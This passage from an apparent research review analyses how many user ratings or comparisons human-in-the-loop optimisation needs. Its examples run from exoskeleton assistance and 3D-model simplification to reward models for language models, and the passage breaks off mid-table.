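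Participants settled on a preferred setting in an average of 105 seconds. When they repeated the search, their choices varied with a standard deviation of 1.7 newton-metres in strength and 1.5% of the gait cycle in timing. Preferred strength ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres, a spread nearly seven times the standard deviation, so people wanted different amounts of help.

The evidence for personal differences in timing is weaker. Preferred timing ranged from 54.1% to 59.2% of the gait cycle, a spread of 5.1 percentage points. If all 24 people wanted the same timing and each answered once, with random error that had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their answers would typically span nearly six points. The range is more convincing if each person's figure averages several trials, since averaging reduces the scatter.

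This scatter also limits how finely anyone can usefully tune the device. If two settings count as different only when they are at least two standard deviations apart, the range of preferred strengths contains between three and four distinguishable levels, and the range of timings about two. That makes roughly six combinations, and a handful of reliable answers could be enough to identify the right one. After that, more questions will mostly measure the wearer's own variation.

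Novices also chose stronger assistance as the experiment went on, and people who already knew exoskeletons chose stronger assistance than the novices. The change within the novice group is better evidence of adaptation than the difference between the groups, because people who work with exoskeletons may differ from novices in other ways. The novices' change also matches the slow rise in peak torque in the ankle training study. A novice who has stopped wanting to change a setting may therefore find it too weak a few weeks later.

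### Fifty choices with help from earlier wearers

A grid works well for two settings but not for four. Lee, Shetty and colleagues (2023), in *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, tuned the peak torque, its timing, and how the torque builds up and falls away. The University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* explains how the method used data from the earlier grid experiment:

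1. Before the experiment, the team trained a neural network on the earlier wearers' preferences, so that it could rank new settings by how much a wearer would probably like them.
2. An evolutionary algorithm generated variations on settings that those wearers had preferred.
3. The neural network ranked the variations, and the exoskeleton offered the most promising one alongside the wearer's previous choice.
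4. The wearer tried both for as long as they liked and had to pick one.
5. The algorithm generated new variations in response to that choice, and the cycle continued for up to 50 choices.
6. In a final check, the wearer compared the resulting setting with 10 random but plausible ones.

The university reported 14 participants, while the published dataset covers 13, with three trials each. Preferred settings stabilised after an average of 43 choices, with a spread of 7. Nobody could make more than 50 choices, so the experiment could not record preferences that stabilised later, and the true average may be higher.

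In the final check, wearers chose the tuned setting over a random one 88% of the time. The search found something people liked, but a random setting is easy to beat. If a wearer's judgement is perfect, winning 88% of comparisons means that the tuned setting is better than 88% of the available settings and that the other 12% are at least as good. If those 12% form a box centred on the best setting, the box covers 59% of the range of each of the four dials, because 0.59⁴ is about 0.12. The tuned setting could be at a corner of that box, with every dial about 30% of its range away from the best value.

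Alternatively, the search may have found the best setting and the wearer chosen wrongly 12% of the time. We can't tell from the final check whether the search or the wearer's judgment was imperfect. Comparing the tuned setting with settings more similar to it would help, but the wearer would find each comparison harder to judge.

The plateau also has more than one possible explanation. A wearer who keeps choosing the same setting may have reached the best one, or the neural network may have stopped proposing better ones, particularly if the wearer's preferences differ from those of the people in the training data. In the second case, the network would be limiting progress, and collecting more choices without changing it might not help.

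### Twelve questions, then twenty

Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, needed no data from earlier wearers. For eight healthy people, they tuned the strength, peak time and rise time of a hip exoskeleton's push in each direction, six features in all. The software generated 40 random assistance patterns per person and chose which pairs to compare. The wearer walked for 20 seconds with each pattern in a pair and said which was better. Tuning ended after 12 comparisons, a number the researchers had chosen in a pilot study.

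The method needed so few questions partly because it treats utility as a weighted sum of the six features, so it only has to learn six weights. This means that if a later peak is better than an early one, an even later peak must be better still, so the model can't represent a wearer who likes a moderate value best. All eight people ended with the extension push peaking near the early end of the allowed range, at an average of 10.9% of the gait cycle when the limits were 10% and 20%, so the range may have limited the result.

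To check the final settings, the researchers compared each one with versions that changed a torque by 2 newton-metres or a timing by 7% of the gait cycle. These are large changes, since the torque dials covered only 3 newton-metres and the timing dials 10 percentage points. Most people chose their own setting, but the check failed for four of the eight when the researchers changed the rise times. Ramella and colleagues suggest that people care less about rise time once the strength and peak time suit them. Rise time also seemed to matter little for energy use in the ankle experiments, so tuning it probably wouldn't do much for either preference or energy use.

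In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton, but they used a Gaussian process, which can represent a preference for a moderate value. All five participants already knew the device. They made 20 comparisons in each tuning run and repeated the procedure at three walking speeds. They could also say that they had no preference, which the software recorded as one vote for each option.

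A run, including the final check, took an average of 20.6 minutes. Wearers preferred the tuned setting to a random one 90.7% of the time. Liu and colleagues report both two and five of these comparisons per run. The percentages fit five, which would mean that wearers chose the tuned setting in 136 of 150 comparisons. They chose it less often when the random setting was similar to it, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

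A success rate of about 91% with six dials is even less demanding than Lee and colleagues' 88% with four. By the same calculation as before, the settings that are at least as good could fill a box covering 67% of each dial's range.

The torque patterns barely changed in the later rounds, and Liu and colleagues infer from this that the search converged. But the software drew 90% of its candidates from a distribution centred on settings that the wearer already seemed to like, so the later patterns would have tended to resemble one another even if a better setting existed elsewhere.

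### When the wearer decides to stop

Schäfer and colleagues had eleven people who had never used an exoskeleton adjust four timings of a hip device with a thumbstick while they walked, stopping when they felt they had found their preferred assistance. This took an average of 10.9 minutes, about half the 21.4 minutes that Ding and colleagues' breath-based search took to tune two timings. The median participant tried about 30 settings.

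The preferred settings reduced energy use by 16.6% compared with zero torque. The researchers then shifted each timing earlier or later by 4% or 8% of the stride, and none of the four shifts had a significant effect on energy use. In all but two cases, energy use was equivalent within a margin of 5%. Yet people's preferred timings differed by up to 22.5% of the stride.

As with the stair-climbing settings, the scatter may arise because a range of timings feels about equally good, or timing may affect comfort more than it affects energy use. Repeating the search with the same people would help distinguish these explanations, as it did in Ingraham and colleagues' experiment. Energy use might also have changed more if the researchers had shifted several timings at once.

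The way people searched suggests that some stopped too early. They changed one timing at a time in 97.5% of cases, and some explored in only one direction from the starting value. If two timings have to change together to improve the assistance, changing either one alone may make it worse. People's steps also did not get smaller over time, although Schäfer and colleagues had expected them to as people closed in on a preference. The researchers recommend that software guide the exploration while the person continues to judge the results.

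### Sharing answers between walking speeds

A wearer who tunes an exoskeleton at one speed may have to start again at another. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, tested whether answers given in one condition could reduce the number needed in the next. Their model treats preferences at similar speeds as correlated. In simulations with five evenly spaced conditions, the assumed correlation between the utilities of the same setting was 0.88 for neighbouring conditions and 0.14 for the two most distant. An answer at a slow walk therefore strongly affects the estimates for a slightly faster walk but has little effect on those for the fastest.

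Baek and colleagues applied the model to recorded preferences from nine healthy adults. Some of the data came from ankle assistance at different walking speeds, and the rest from elbow assistance with different loads and levels of fatigue. For each person and condition, they estimated a full map of preferences from all the answers. They then gave the model only five trials per condition and measured how closely its map matched the full one.

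Sharing answers raised the average correlation with the full map from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow. Without sharing, the software would have needed about eight trials per ankle condition and six per elbow condition to match these results, so sharing cut the number of trials by about 37% for the ankle and 17% for the elbow.

The savings depend on preferences changing gradually. When the simulated preferences had little in common across conditions, sharing information between them gave worse estimates than learning each condition separately. The full maps are also estimates, built from the same people's noisy answers. Baek and colleagues have not yet used the method to choose settings for a person during live tuning, so they don't know whether the savings would carry over.

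### Keeping comfort and effort apart

A wearer's preference for one setting can involve a compromise between goals such as saving energy and staying comfortable. Suppose setting A saves 20% of the wearer's energy and gets a comfort rating of 3, while B saves 15% and gets a 5. Neither is better on both measures, and the wearer might choose A for a long hike and B for a walk around town. A third setting that saves 12% and gets a 4 is worse than B on both, so there is no reason to keep it. The settings that remain after all such inferior options are removed form the Pareto set.

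*Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* describes a search for this set over three adjustable settings. The software fits one surrogate model to energy use and another to comfort ratings. Before each trial, it randomly weights the two goals and looks for a combination of settings that would do well under that weighting. A breath measurement takes long enough for the wearer to give several comfort ratings while it runs. The search ends after a fixed number of trials, chosen to be as large as possible without tiring the wearer.

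In new trials with the three participants, the settings ranked on each goal largely as the search had predicted. This is a useful check on the trade-off, but it comes from very few people. The method also suggests another explanation for a plateau in preferences. A wearer may reject every new setting because each gain in comfort requires too much extra energy, even though a different balance between the two would suit them better on another day.

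### Rewriting the controller

All of these methods adjust settings that an engineer chose in advance. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (November 2026), Ma, Jiang and colleagues instead had language models write the control code for an elbow exoskeleton and revise it between trials. The models received the wearer's comments, measurements of muscle activity and a record of whether the wearer completed the task. Code from all four model families tested (GPT, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi) gave effective assistance after one revision. Across three arm tasks, muscle activity fell by 29.4% in the biceps and 35.2% in the triceps compared with wearing no exoskeleton.

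Rewriting code could remove a limit in the model that adjusting settings would not, since a revision can change how the controller detects a movement as well as how hard it pushes. However, the experiment had only one participant, and the controllers coped poorly with unexpected situations. Reaching effective assistance after one revision also doesn't show that further revisions would help little.

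### Why the number of questions fell

| Study | People | Settings tuned | When tuning stopped | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 14 | 4 | At 50 choices, with preferences stable after about 43 | Chosen over random settings 88% of the time |
| Ramella and colleagues | 8 | 6 | After 12 comparisons | Usually chosen over altered versions, except for rise times |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 6 | After 20 comparisons | Chosen over random settings 90.7% of the time |
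| Schäfer and colleagues | 11 | 4 | When the wearer felt finished, after about 30 settings | Energy use 16.6% below zero torque |

People's preferences stopped changing after 43 comparisons, whereas 20 and 12 are budgets that the researchers fixed beforehand. A search with a budget of 12 questions will use 12 whether or not the wearer's preferred setting would have kept changing. The lower figures therefore don't show that preferences settled sooner, even as the number of settings rose from four to six.

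Better algorithms may explain part of the difference, but these experiments can't show how much, because neither Ramella and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tuned the same wearers with a competing method. The multi-objective search found better trade-offs than an evolutionary algorithm, and in fewer trials, but that comparison used simulated feedback.

The evidence that prior data helps is clearer. Baek and colleagues compared learning with and without shared answers on the same people's data, and sharing reduced the number of trials by 17% to 37%. Lee and colleagues' neural network also let new wearers skip some exploration, although earlier wearers had already done it. According to the University of Michigan, people in the grid experiment took a couple of hours to discover what was comfortable and could then find it again within minutes. Yet Lee and colleagues' method, which relied most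 on other people's data, also used the most questions, so prior data can't explain the drop to 12.

Easier targets probably explain much of it. Ramella and colleagues' software had to choose among only 40 patterns, all within a narrow range that the researchers had selected for comfort. Twelve two-way answers can distinguish up to 4,096 possibilities, so with only 40 there was plenty of room for mistakes. The tests were also lenient, because the tuned settings only had to beat random or heavily altered ones. Finding a setting that a wearer likes takes far fewer questions than finding the best one, and a setting they like may be all they need, since people perceive some of these differences only coarsely.

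A harder test would have each person choose blind between their tuned setting and a good generic one. Lee and colleagues' final check used 14 people and 10 comparisons each. A test of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a preference if wearers chose their own setting about 62% of the time, assuming their answers were independent.

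## Design tools and interfaces tuned by user ratings

Ratings can also guide software that adjusts the colours of a photograph, the detail of a 3D model or the size of a virtual keyboard. Comparing a few images is usually much faster than walking for minutes in an exoskeleton trial. Tuning can still stall within a few rounds, as it did when professional artists used such a tool in their daily work.

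### Three months with two 3D artists

In work published in 2022, Ou, Buschek and colleagues built a tool for polygon reduction with an industrial partner, which they describe in *The Human in the Infinite Loop*. The surface of a 3D model consists of small flat polygons, and a computer can draw the model faster if there are fewer of them, but removing too many spoils its shape. The reduction algorithm has nine adjustable parameters. Artists can take months or years to master a new algorithm of this kind, so the tool asks them only to judge the results:

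1. The software makes four simplified variants of a model, each with different settings.
2. The artist rates each variant from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), or gives it a 0 if its geometry is faulty.
3. The software converts the ratings into pairwise comparisons. Four different ratings give six comparisons.
4. Preferential Bayesian optimisation uses the comparisons to choose settings for the next four variants.
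5. The cycle repeats until the artist is satisfied or resets the search.

Two full-time artists used the tool for three months and began 549 sequences of this kind. They ended 415 of them in the first round, before asking the software to optimise anything. The other 134 went on to preference ratings and lasted an average of 4.1 rounds. Only 16 of those, or 12%, ended with a satisfactory model.

The 12% probably applies to the harder cases, because an artist who liked one of the first four variants had no reason to continue. Ou and colleagues don't say how many of the 415 short sequences ended because the artist was satisfied, so the tool's success rate could be anywhere from 3%, if none did, to 79%, if all did.

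Ou and colleagues then ran a laboratory study with 20 people, 16 of whom had no experience of 3D modelling. Each person simplified five fairly simple models, such as a teapot and a cow, once with the polygon edges visible and once without. This gave 200 sequences. They lasted an average of 5.1 rounds and stopped at the eleventh if the person was still not satisfied. This time 97 of the sequences (48.5%) ended satisfactorily. The laboratory participants also seem to have been easier to please. The variants they rated excellent had lost an average of 65% of their polygons, against 76% for the artists.

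Neither study included a control group that rated randomly chosen variants, so we can't tell how much the ratings helped. If about 3.3% of possible settings gave an acceptable model, 20 random variants (five rounds of four) would include at least one acceptable model 49% of the time, which matches the success rate in the laboratory.

### Ratings that did not rise

In a successful search, ratings should rise from round to round. Ou and colleagues tested for this in the 79 laboratory sequences that lasted at least four rounds. In 36 of them, the ratings fluctuated around a steady level. Of the other 43, only four showed a significant rise in the average rating. The software's estimate of the best amount of reduction rose in three sequences and fell in six.

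This is weaker evidence of a plateau than it may seem. People stopped when they were satisfied, so many of the most successful sequences were probably too short for the test. The test would also often miss a real but uneven improvement. In a sequence of eight rounds, a rise is significant only if the later round has the higher average in at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs.

A bigger problem is that the average rating in a round may not measure progress. Suppose a person always spreads their ratings out, giving the four variants a 5, a 4, a 3 and a 1. The average is 3.25 in every round, even if all the variants are much better than before. One of the two artists said he tended to rate one variant as terrible in each round. Bayesian optimisation also tries some settings because their results are uncertain, which can pull the average down while the best variant improves. A blind comparison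 of the best variant from each round, made at the end of the session, would be a better measure.

### Identical models rated 4 and 1

The clearest evidence of inconsistent rating comes from a model of a head. The artist rated its four variants 5, 3, 4 and 1, even though the last two were identical.

Half of the six comparisons the optimiser received in that round were useless for ranking the variants. One was between two identical variants. Two others contradicted each other, because the variant rated 3 lost to one of the identical variants and beat the other. The remaining three, all won by the variant rated 5, were consistent.

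Ou and colleagues discussed this and other puzzling ratings with the artists. One artist confirmed that his ratings depended strongly on what he had seen before. He also said he sometimes stopped giving high scores because he had changed his objective, for example from removing more polygons to preserving more visual quality. The other artist had rated all four variants of a wheel as excellent, although one had faulty geometry on the back. The tool had shown him the wheel from the front, and he had not noticed the damage.

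From these interviews and the rating data, Ou and colleagues propose several explanations:

- **Anchoring** is the influence of earlier information on a later judgement. A mediocre variant may get a high rating after several bad ones and a low rating after several good ones.
- **Loss aversion** is the tendency to give more weight to losses than to equal gains. A user who has found a decent variant may reject unfamiliar ones that are objectively better.
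- **Changing goals** make earlier ratings misleading, because the software continues to optimise for what the person used to want.
- **Loss of precision** may set in once a person has seen several good results, so that they notice further improvements less reliably.

A loss of precision would increase rater noise. The other three are mostly forms of adaptation, because the person's standards change while the software models them as fixed. The software's noise model can't correct for this because it treats errors as random, whereas a changed goal shifts many ratings in the same direction.

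The interviews support anchoring and changing goals more directly than the other two explanations. Ratings would look less consistent late in a search even if the person judged just as precisely, because the remaining differences are smaller. The faulty wheel could be an oversight caused by the camera angle. Ou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis shows correlations and does not identify causes.

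### Twenty ratings for nine parameters

Ou and colleagues argue that the failures probably began with human error, because the software started every sequence with the same assumptions. Constant assumptions can't explain why one sequence succeeds and another fails, but the software could still have contributed, since poor assumptions could make most sequences fail.

The software also had very little data, with an average of about 20 rated variants per laboratory sequence and about 16 per field sequence. A general quadratic function of nine parameters has 54 coefficients besides the constant, so 20 ratings can't determine even this simple approximation of a person's taste. In the simulations of preferential optimisation described earlier, Menn and colleagues allowed ten evaluations per setting. The same allowance for nine parameters would be 90 variants, or about 23 rounds, more than twice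 the laboratory maximum.

With so little data, the result depends heavily on the surrogate's kernel. Ou and colleagues used a Matérn kernel with a length scale of 2 for all nine parameters. They don't specify the parameters' ranges, but if each ran from 0 to 1, two settings at opposite ends of one parameter's range would have a correlation of 0.83. The software would then predict that a person likes them about equally. In practice, one parameter might have a large effect on the model and another almost none. When a small change in an important parameter ruins a model, such a surrogate can account for the sudden drop in rating only by treating much of it as noise, so the person would appear inconsistent even if every rating was accurate.

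The reduction algorithm may also have been a limit. Ou and colleagues say that such algorithms often produce unusable results for large models and awkward shapes, and the artists' models could have millions of polygons. Some of these models may have had no satisfactory setting.

These problems may all have contributed. *The Intelligence in the Loop* (Ou, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, attributes the unstable preferences and poor results to both cognitive limits and unrealistic assumptions in the software.

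### How to separate the causes

A follow-up experiment could test each explanation separately, using the same tool and 3D models.

| Test | Result to look for | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same variant twice in one round | The two copies often get different ratings | Rater noise |
| Show an early variant again in a later round | Its rating shifts consistently in one direction | Adaptation |
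| Replace the person with a simulated rater who is consistent and never changes | The search still fails within five rounds | Too few ratings, an unsuitable surrogate or model limits |
| Let an expert adjust all nine parameters by hand, with plenty of time | No setting is satisfactory | Model limits |

The simulated rater would be the most informative test, because it removes noise and adaptation. Its utility could be a weighted sum of two quantities that Ou and colleagues already calculate, the share of polygons removed and the visual similarity to the original. If the search succeeds with this rater in 25 rounds but not in five, the budget was too small. If it still fails after 25 rounds, even though the expert has shown that a good setting exists, the surrogate is the more likely problem. Researchers could then add as much noise as they measured with the duplicates, to see how much worse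 the search becomes.

To test for anchoring, researchers could randomly assign people to see good or poor variants in the first round, then show everyone the same four variants in the second. Any systematic difference between the groups' second-round ratings would come from the first round. Ou and colleagues themselves suggest simulated users and occasional repeats of earlier results, although repeats would take up some of the person's time.

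### Novices and experienced users

A later experiment eased several of these limits, though it was designed to study expertise. Ou, Mayer and Butz (2023), in *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, recruited people online and analysed data from 60 of them. Twenty people summarised news articles, 20 enhanced the colours of photographs and 20 simplified 3D models. Each search involved only four or five parameters and could last up to 20 rounds. The software used a version of EUBO, the acquisition function described earlier, that allows for noisy answers. People could mark a variant "I don't know" instead of guessing.

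Ratings still rose by an average of only 0.002 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.04 over 20 rounds. This makes it less likely that a shortage of ratings was the whole problem in the earlier study. However, people again rated four variants against one another in each round, so the average could have stayed level while the results improved.

Ou and colleagues mainly asked whether experience with the task led to better results. They divided the participants in each task into novice, intermediate and experienced groups, based on skills and work history. They found that novices achieved about the same objective quality as experienced participants, except that the experienced group was slightly better at preserving the surface of the 3D models.

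Novices and experienced participants may have got equally good results only because their feedback had little effect on the measured outcomes. In the text task, no quality measure changed significantly from round to round. Summaries were about 53 words long for both groups and became only 0.12 words shorter per round, a change that could be due to chance. The photograph task has a different weakness, because its measures show how much the brightness, contrast and colours changed, not whether the photograph looks better.

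The experienced participants were less satisfied with their results. Ou and colleagues suggest that novices stop when a result is good enough, while people with more expertise apply more criteria and keep looking for something better. Experienced participants ran significantly more rounds than novices in the photograph task but not in the other two tasks, so the evidence that expertise prolongs the search is limited.

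How the researchers measured satisfaction may also explain part of the difference. One of the four questions asked whether participants thought they could make a better version themselves, and skilled people have good reason to say yes. The groups were small, with six or seven people each, and none of the 20 people who simplified 3D models, including those described as "experienced", had more than a year of work experience in the field.

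Still, the result is a reason for caution about using satisfaction to decide when to stop. A novice who stops after six rounds may have reached the best available result, or may not notice what is wrong with the current one. An expert who is still dissatisfied after 20 rounds may want something that the adjustable settings can't produce. Ou and colleagues suggest treating experts' dissatisfaction as a sign that the underlying algorithm needs improvement.

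### Designers with and without an optimiser

The people in these experiments judged results, but the software always chose what to try next. Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested how this compares with letting people lead the search. They asked 40 novice designers to improve a way of touching distant objects in virtual reality. The user's virtual hand follows the real one at close range, but beyond a certain distance it moves further than the real hand. If the real hand is at distance r from the shoulder, the virtual hand is at

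r + k(r − D)²

once r is greater than D. The designers had to choose D and k, as well as the strength of a vibration and how close to the target it started. They had two goals, to reach targets quickly and to avoid overshooting them.

Half of the designers worked alone for up to an hour, using sliders to change the parameters. They could try a design informally or run a formal test, in which they touched 36 targets and saw their average speed and error. The other half formally tested 40 designs, the first ten chosen at random and the rest by Bayesian optimisation. Everyone then picked three final designs and tested them again in random order. The optimiser group had to pick from the search's best trade-offs between speed and accuracy.

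| | Designer led the search | Optimiser led the search |
|---|---|---|
| Average overshoot | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Average time to reach a target | 1,120 ms | 1,185 ms |
| Time spent on the design | 52 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Designs tried | 271, including 12.5 formal tests | 40, all formal tests |
| Mental demand score | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Effort score | 24.9 | 13.7 |
| Expressiveness score | 44.9 | 23.0 |

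The difference in overshoot was statistically significant, but the difference in speed was not. People in the optimiser group reported less mental demand and effort, although their overall workload score was not significantly lower. They felt much less in control of the process and felt less ownership of the result. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their final designs.

Practice may explain some of the improvement in accuracy. The optimiser group touched 1,440 targets in formal tests, compared with about 450 for the designers who worked alone, and spent 50% more time on the task. The designers who worked alone also touched targets in informal trials, so the true gap in practice was smaller. A fairer test would have new users try the final designs from both groups.

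The designers who worked alone tried nearly seven times as many designs but covered less of the range of possible settings. Six of the 20 described anchoring, such as spending most of their time fine-tuning while leaving many alternatives unexplored. One believed that the completion time could be lower but couldn't find a way to reduce it. Another was unhappy with a design but didn't want to take the time to start again. Their progress could therefore stop while better designs remained available, much as Schäfer and colleagues' exoskeleton wearers sometimes searched in only one direction.

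The optimiser avoided this by moving widely across the range, but that confused people, who expected each design to be better than the last. Some thought the software was broken when it proposed a worse one. One participant wanted a smaller gap between the vibration and the target, but had no way to tell the software. Such a request could have saved several trials, so restricting people to test results or ratings can slow the search. Chan and colleagues recommend letting designers steer the optimiser with partial ideas, and showing them when it is exploring and when it is refining a good design.

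### Starting from earlier users' data

Another way to save trials is a warm start, which uses data from earlier users to choose a new user's first settings. *Continual Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* tests this on a floating keyboard in virtual reality. The software adjusts the keyboard's size and distance, and measures typing speed after each phrase. A neural network trained on models of all previous users chooses the first settings. From the sixth phrase onwards, the software gradually shifts to relying on the new user's own results.

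Twelve people typed ten phrases with this method, ten with standard Bayesian optimisation and ten with a keyboard that they had adjusted themselves beforehand. Measured by each person's best typing speed so far, the warm start was significantly ahead of standard Bayesian optimisation only at phrases 2 to 5. Standard Bayesian optimisation was still testing random keyboards then, as it did for the first six of its ten trials. The warm start helped mainly by replacing this poor early phase.

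Averaged over all phrases, regret was 2.9 words per minute with the warm start, 5.3 with standard Bayesian optimisation and 3.7 with manual adjustment. The difference between the warm start and manual adjustment was not statistically significant. People made about five adjustments by hand, on average, before they began typing.

A curve of the best result so far can rise through luck or practice alone, as in the exoskeleton searches. The manually adjusted keyboard did not change during the ten phrases, yet the analysis found no significant difference in how the three curves rose. The plateau at the end of each curve is therefore weak evidence that the software had found the best keyboard.

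The seventh and later participants had significantly lower regret than the first three. But the first three also had to try six, four and two random keyboards respectively, and nobody after them tried any, so some of the improvement may come from dropping the random trials.

Li, Liao and Holz (2025), in *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences*, used preferences from earlier sessions to give new users a warm start. People edited photographs to fit a theme such as "warm" or "cold", using 12 parameters for brightness, contrast and colour. In each round they picked their favourite of 25 versions of the photograph. The software kept a separate preference model for each earlier session and gave more weight to the models that agreed with the new user's choices. The earlier models had the most influence in the first three rounds.

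There were 12 people in each of three groups, and everyone edited 16 photographs.

| Data available at the start | Satisfied within 15 rounds | Average rounds until satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 9.5 |
| Earlier users with the same themes | 97% | 5.9 |
| Earlier users with different themes | 96% | 7.4 |

The averages leave out the searches in which the person was never satisfied, which makes the group without earlier data look better than it was. If we count each of those searches as 15 rounds, the averages become about 10.8, 6.1 and 7.7. The warm start therefore probably saves more rounds than Li and colleagues report. A smaller test on lighting in a virtual room, with seven parameters and ten people, had a similar result. People needed 6.9 rounds without earlier data and 4.1 with it, or 5.3 if the theme was new.

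Even without earlier data, 77% of the photograph searches succeeded, although they had more parameters than the 3D artists' tool. A search of this length can therefore succeed with many parameters. The photograph task may have been easier, because many combinations of colours can look warm. Each choice from 25 images also gives 24 comparisons, while the 3D tool gives at most six per round.

People who used the warm start were satisfied sooner and reported greater satisfaction with their results, but nobody compared the groups' images blind, so it is unclear whether their final images were better. In Li and colleagues' simulations, where the true utility is known, warm starts improved the final results, with 86% less regret at the end of the search. Whether this would hold for people depends on how similar their tastes are to those of earlier users.

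A warm start can make the search worse if users' tastes differ too much. Li and colleagues give the example of software that has learned mostly from people who wanted warm-toned images and then misleads someone who wants a cold one. They also warn that a person may start out wanting a subtle warm effect and end up preferring a dramatic vintage one. They suggest giving less weight to older choices so that the software can adapt.

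Warm starts also have diminishing returns. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which data from additional users helped less and less after a certain point, although they did not test this themselves. Collecting the data is also expensive. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* proposes training the optimiser on simulated users instead, and applies this to a mid-air keyboard. This spares the first real users a long search, but the training transfers only if the simulated users behave enough like real ones.

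The 3D artists' tool had no warm start. It began each sequence with the same assumptions, so three months of ratings from the same two people did not shorten their next search. Rerunning the tool with those ratings as a starting point would help show how much of its failure came from having too little data.

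## Reward models for language models: what more comparisons add

The 3D artists' tool had about 20 ratings to learn from in each search. Developers of language models pool answers from many people, so they can train a reward model on hundreds of thousands of comparisons, but returns still diminish. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then tested how often each model gave the higher score to the summary a person had chosen. Doubling the number of comparisons raised this accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the model, from 160 million up to 13 billion parameters, raised it by about 1.8%.

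A constant gain per doubling means each comparison adds less than the one before. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 takes three doublings and adds about 3.3%. If the trend continued, the next 3.3% would take a total of 512,000 comparisons, and the 3.3% after that about 4 million.

A theory from 2026 predicts diminishing returns from more comparisons even if every label is correct and the reward model can represent any reward function. Noisy raters or a small reward model could also cause diminishing returns.

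### Better responses are rarer

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats learning from comparisons as a search for the best item in a random sample. Suppose the true rewards of a language model's possible responses follow a normal distribution, and someone can pick the best of a given number of them.

| Responses to choose from | Average reward of the best, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain over the previous row |
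|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 0.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.48 |

The same arithmetic made the highest-scoring of 20 equally good exoskeleton settings look better than it was. Here the responses differ in quality, so the gain is real, but each row of the table requires ten times as many responses as the row above.

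In Aouad and colleagues' model, true rewards have a standard deviation of σ, and each possible response suits a given prompt with probability p. A developer has M comparisons and a budget K, which is the largest KL divergence allowed between the tuned model and the starting one. The gain in average reward over the starting model is then at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where log is the natural logarithm. The limit that depends on M comes from the following argument:

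1. M comparisons include at most 2M different responses. They contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gives only the average reward.
2. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the new prompt.
3. Suppose the comparisons revealed the exact reward of each of these responses. The developer could then do no better than pick the highest, or fall back on an average response if all of them were worse than that.
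4. For any positive number t, the average gain from this strategy is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. Choosing the t that makes this expression smallest gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Step 4 works because the exponential of the highest reward can't exceed the sum of the exponentials of all the rewards, and for normally distributed rewards the average of each exponential has a simple formula. Since step 3 assumes perfect knowledge of every compared response, the limit holds regardless of the raters' accuracy or the reward model's size.

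The limit that depends on K has the same form, with K in place of log(1 + 2pM). It arises because a model close to its starting point can't produce very rare responses most of the time. For example, generating N responses and keeping the best has a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for ten responses and 3.6 for a hundred. The number of responses to choose from therefore grows exponentially with K, but the gain grows only with the square root of K. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should increase K in step with log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

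They also prove that a developer can come close to the ceiling by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, that covers 774 responses. As M and K grow, the guaranteed gain approaches at least 71% of the ceiling. With noisy labels, ranking the responses by their share of wins works almost as well once there are enough of them. Noise lowers the gain at any M but does not change how the gain grows in the long run.

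The growth is very slow. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises from 2.53 to 3.55, so 500 times as much data increases it by only 40%. Another 40% would take about 60 billion comparisons. The ceiling can rise faster at first if p is small, because few of the early comparisons are then relevant to a new prompt. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, it nearly triples with p = 0.001 but rises by only 37% with p = 1.

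### A test with 300,000 comparisons

To test the predicted shape, Aouad and colleagues replaced human raters with a fixed 70-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true rewards. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, had a language model write 600 responses to each, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. The reward model labelled the pairs, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

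For the evaluation, the language model wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers used the small reward models to pick the best of N responses, for many values of N up to 8,192. They then looked up the true reward of each pick and recorded the highest average gain over all values of N. They also tried exponential tilting, which makes high-scoring responses more likely instead of always choosing the top one, and got similar results.

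They then fitted four curves to the gains at ten dataset sizes. For best-of-N selection, the table gives each curve's R², the share of the variation in the gains that it accounts for. In the noisy-label rows, the Bradley-Terry formula set the probability of each label, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the perfect ones.

| Reward model | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
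| 0.6 billion parameters | Perfect | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

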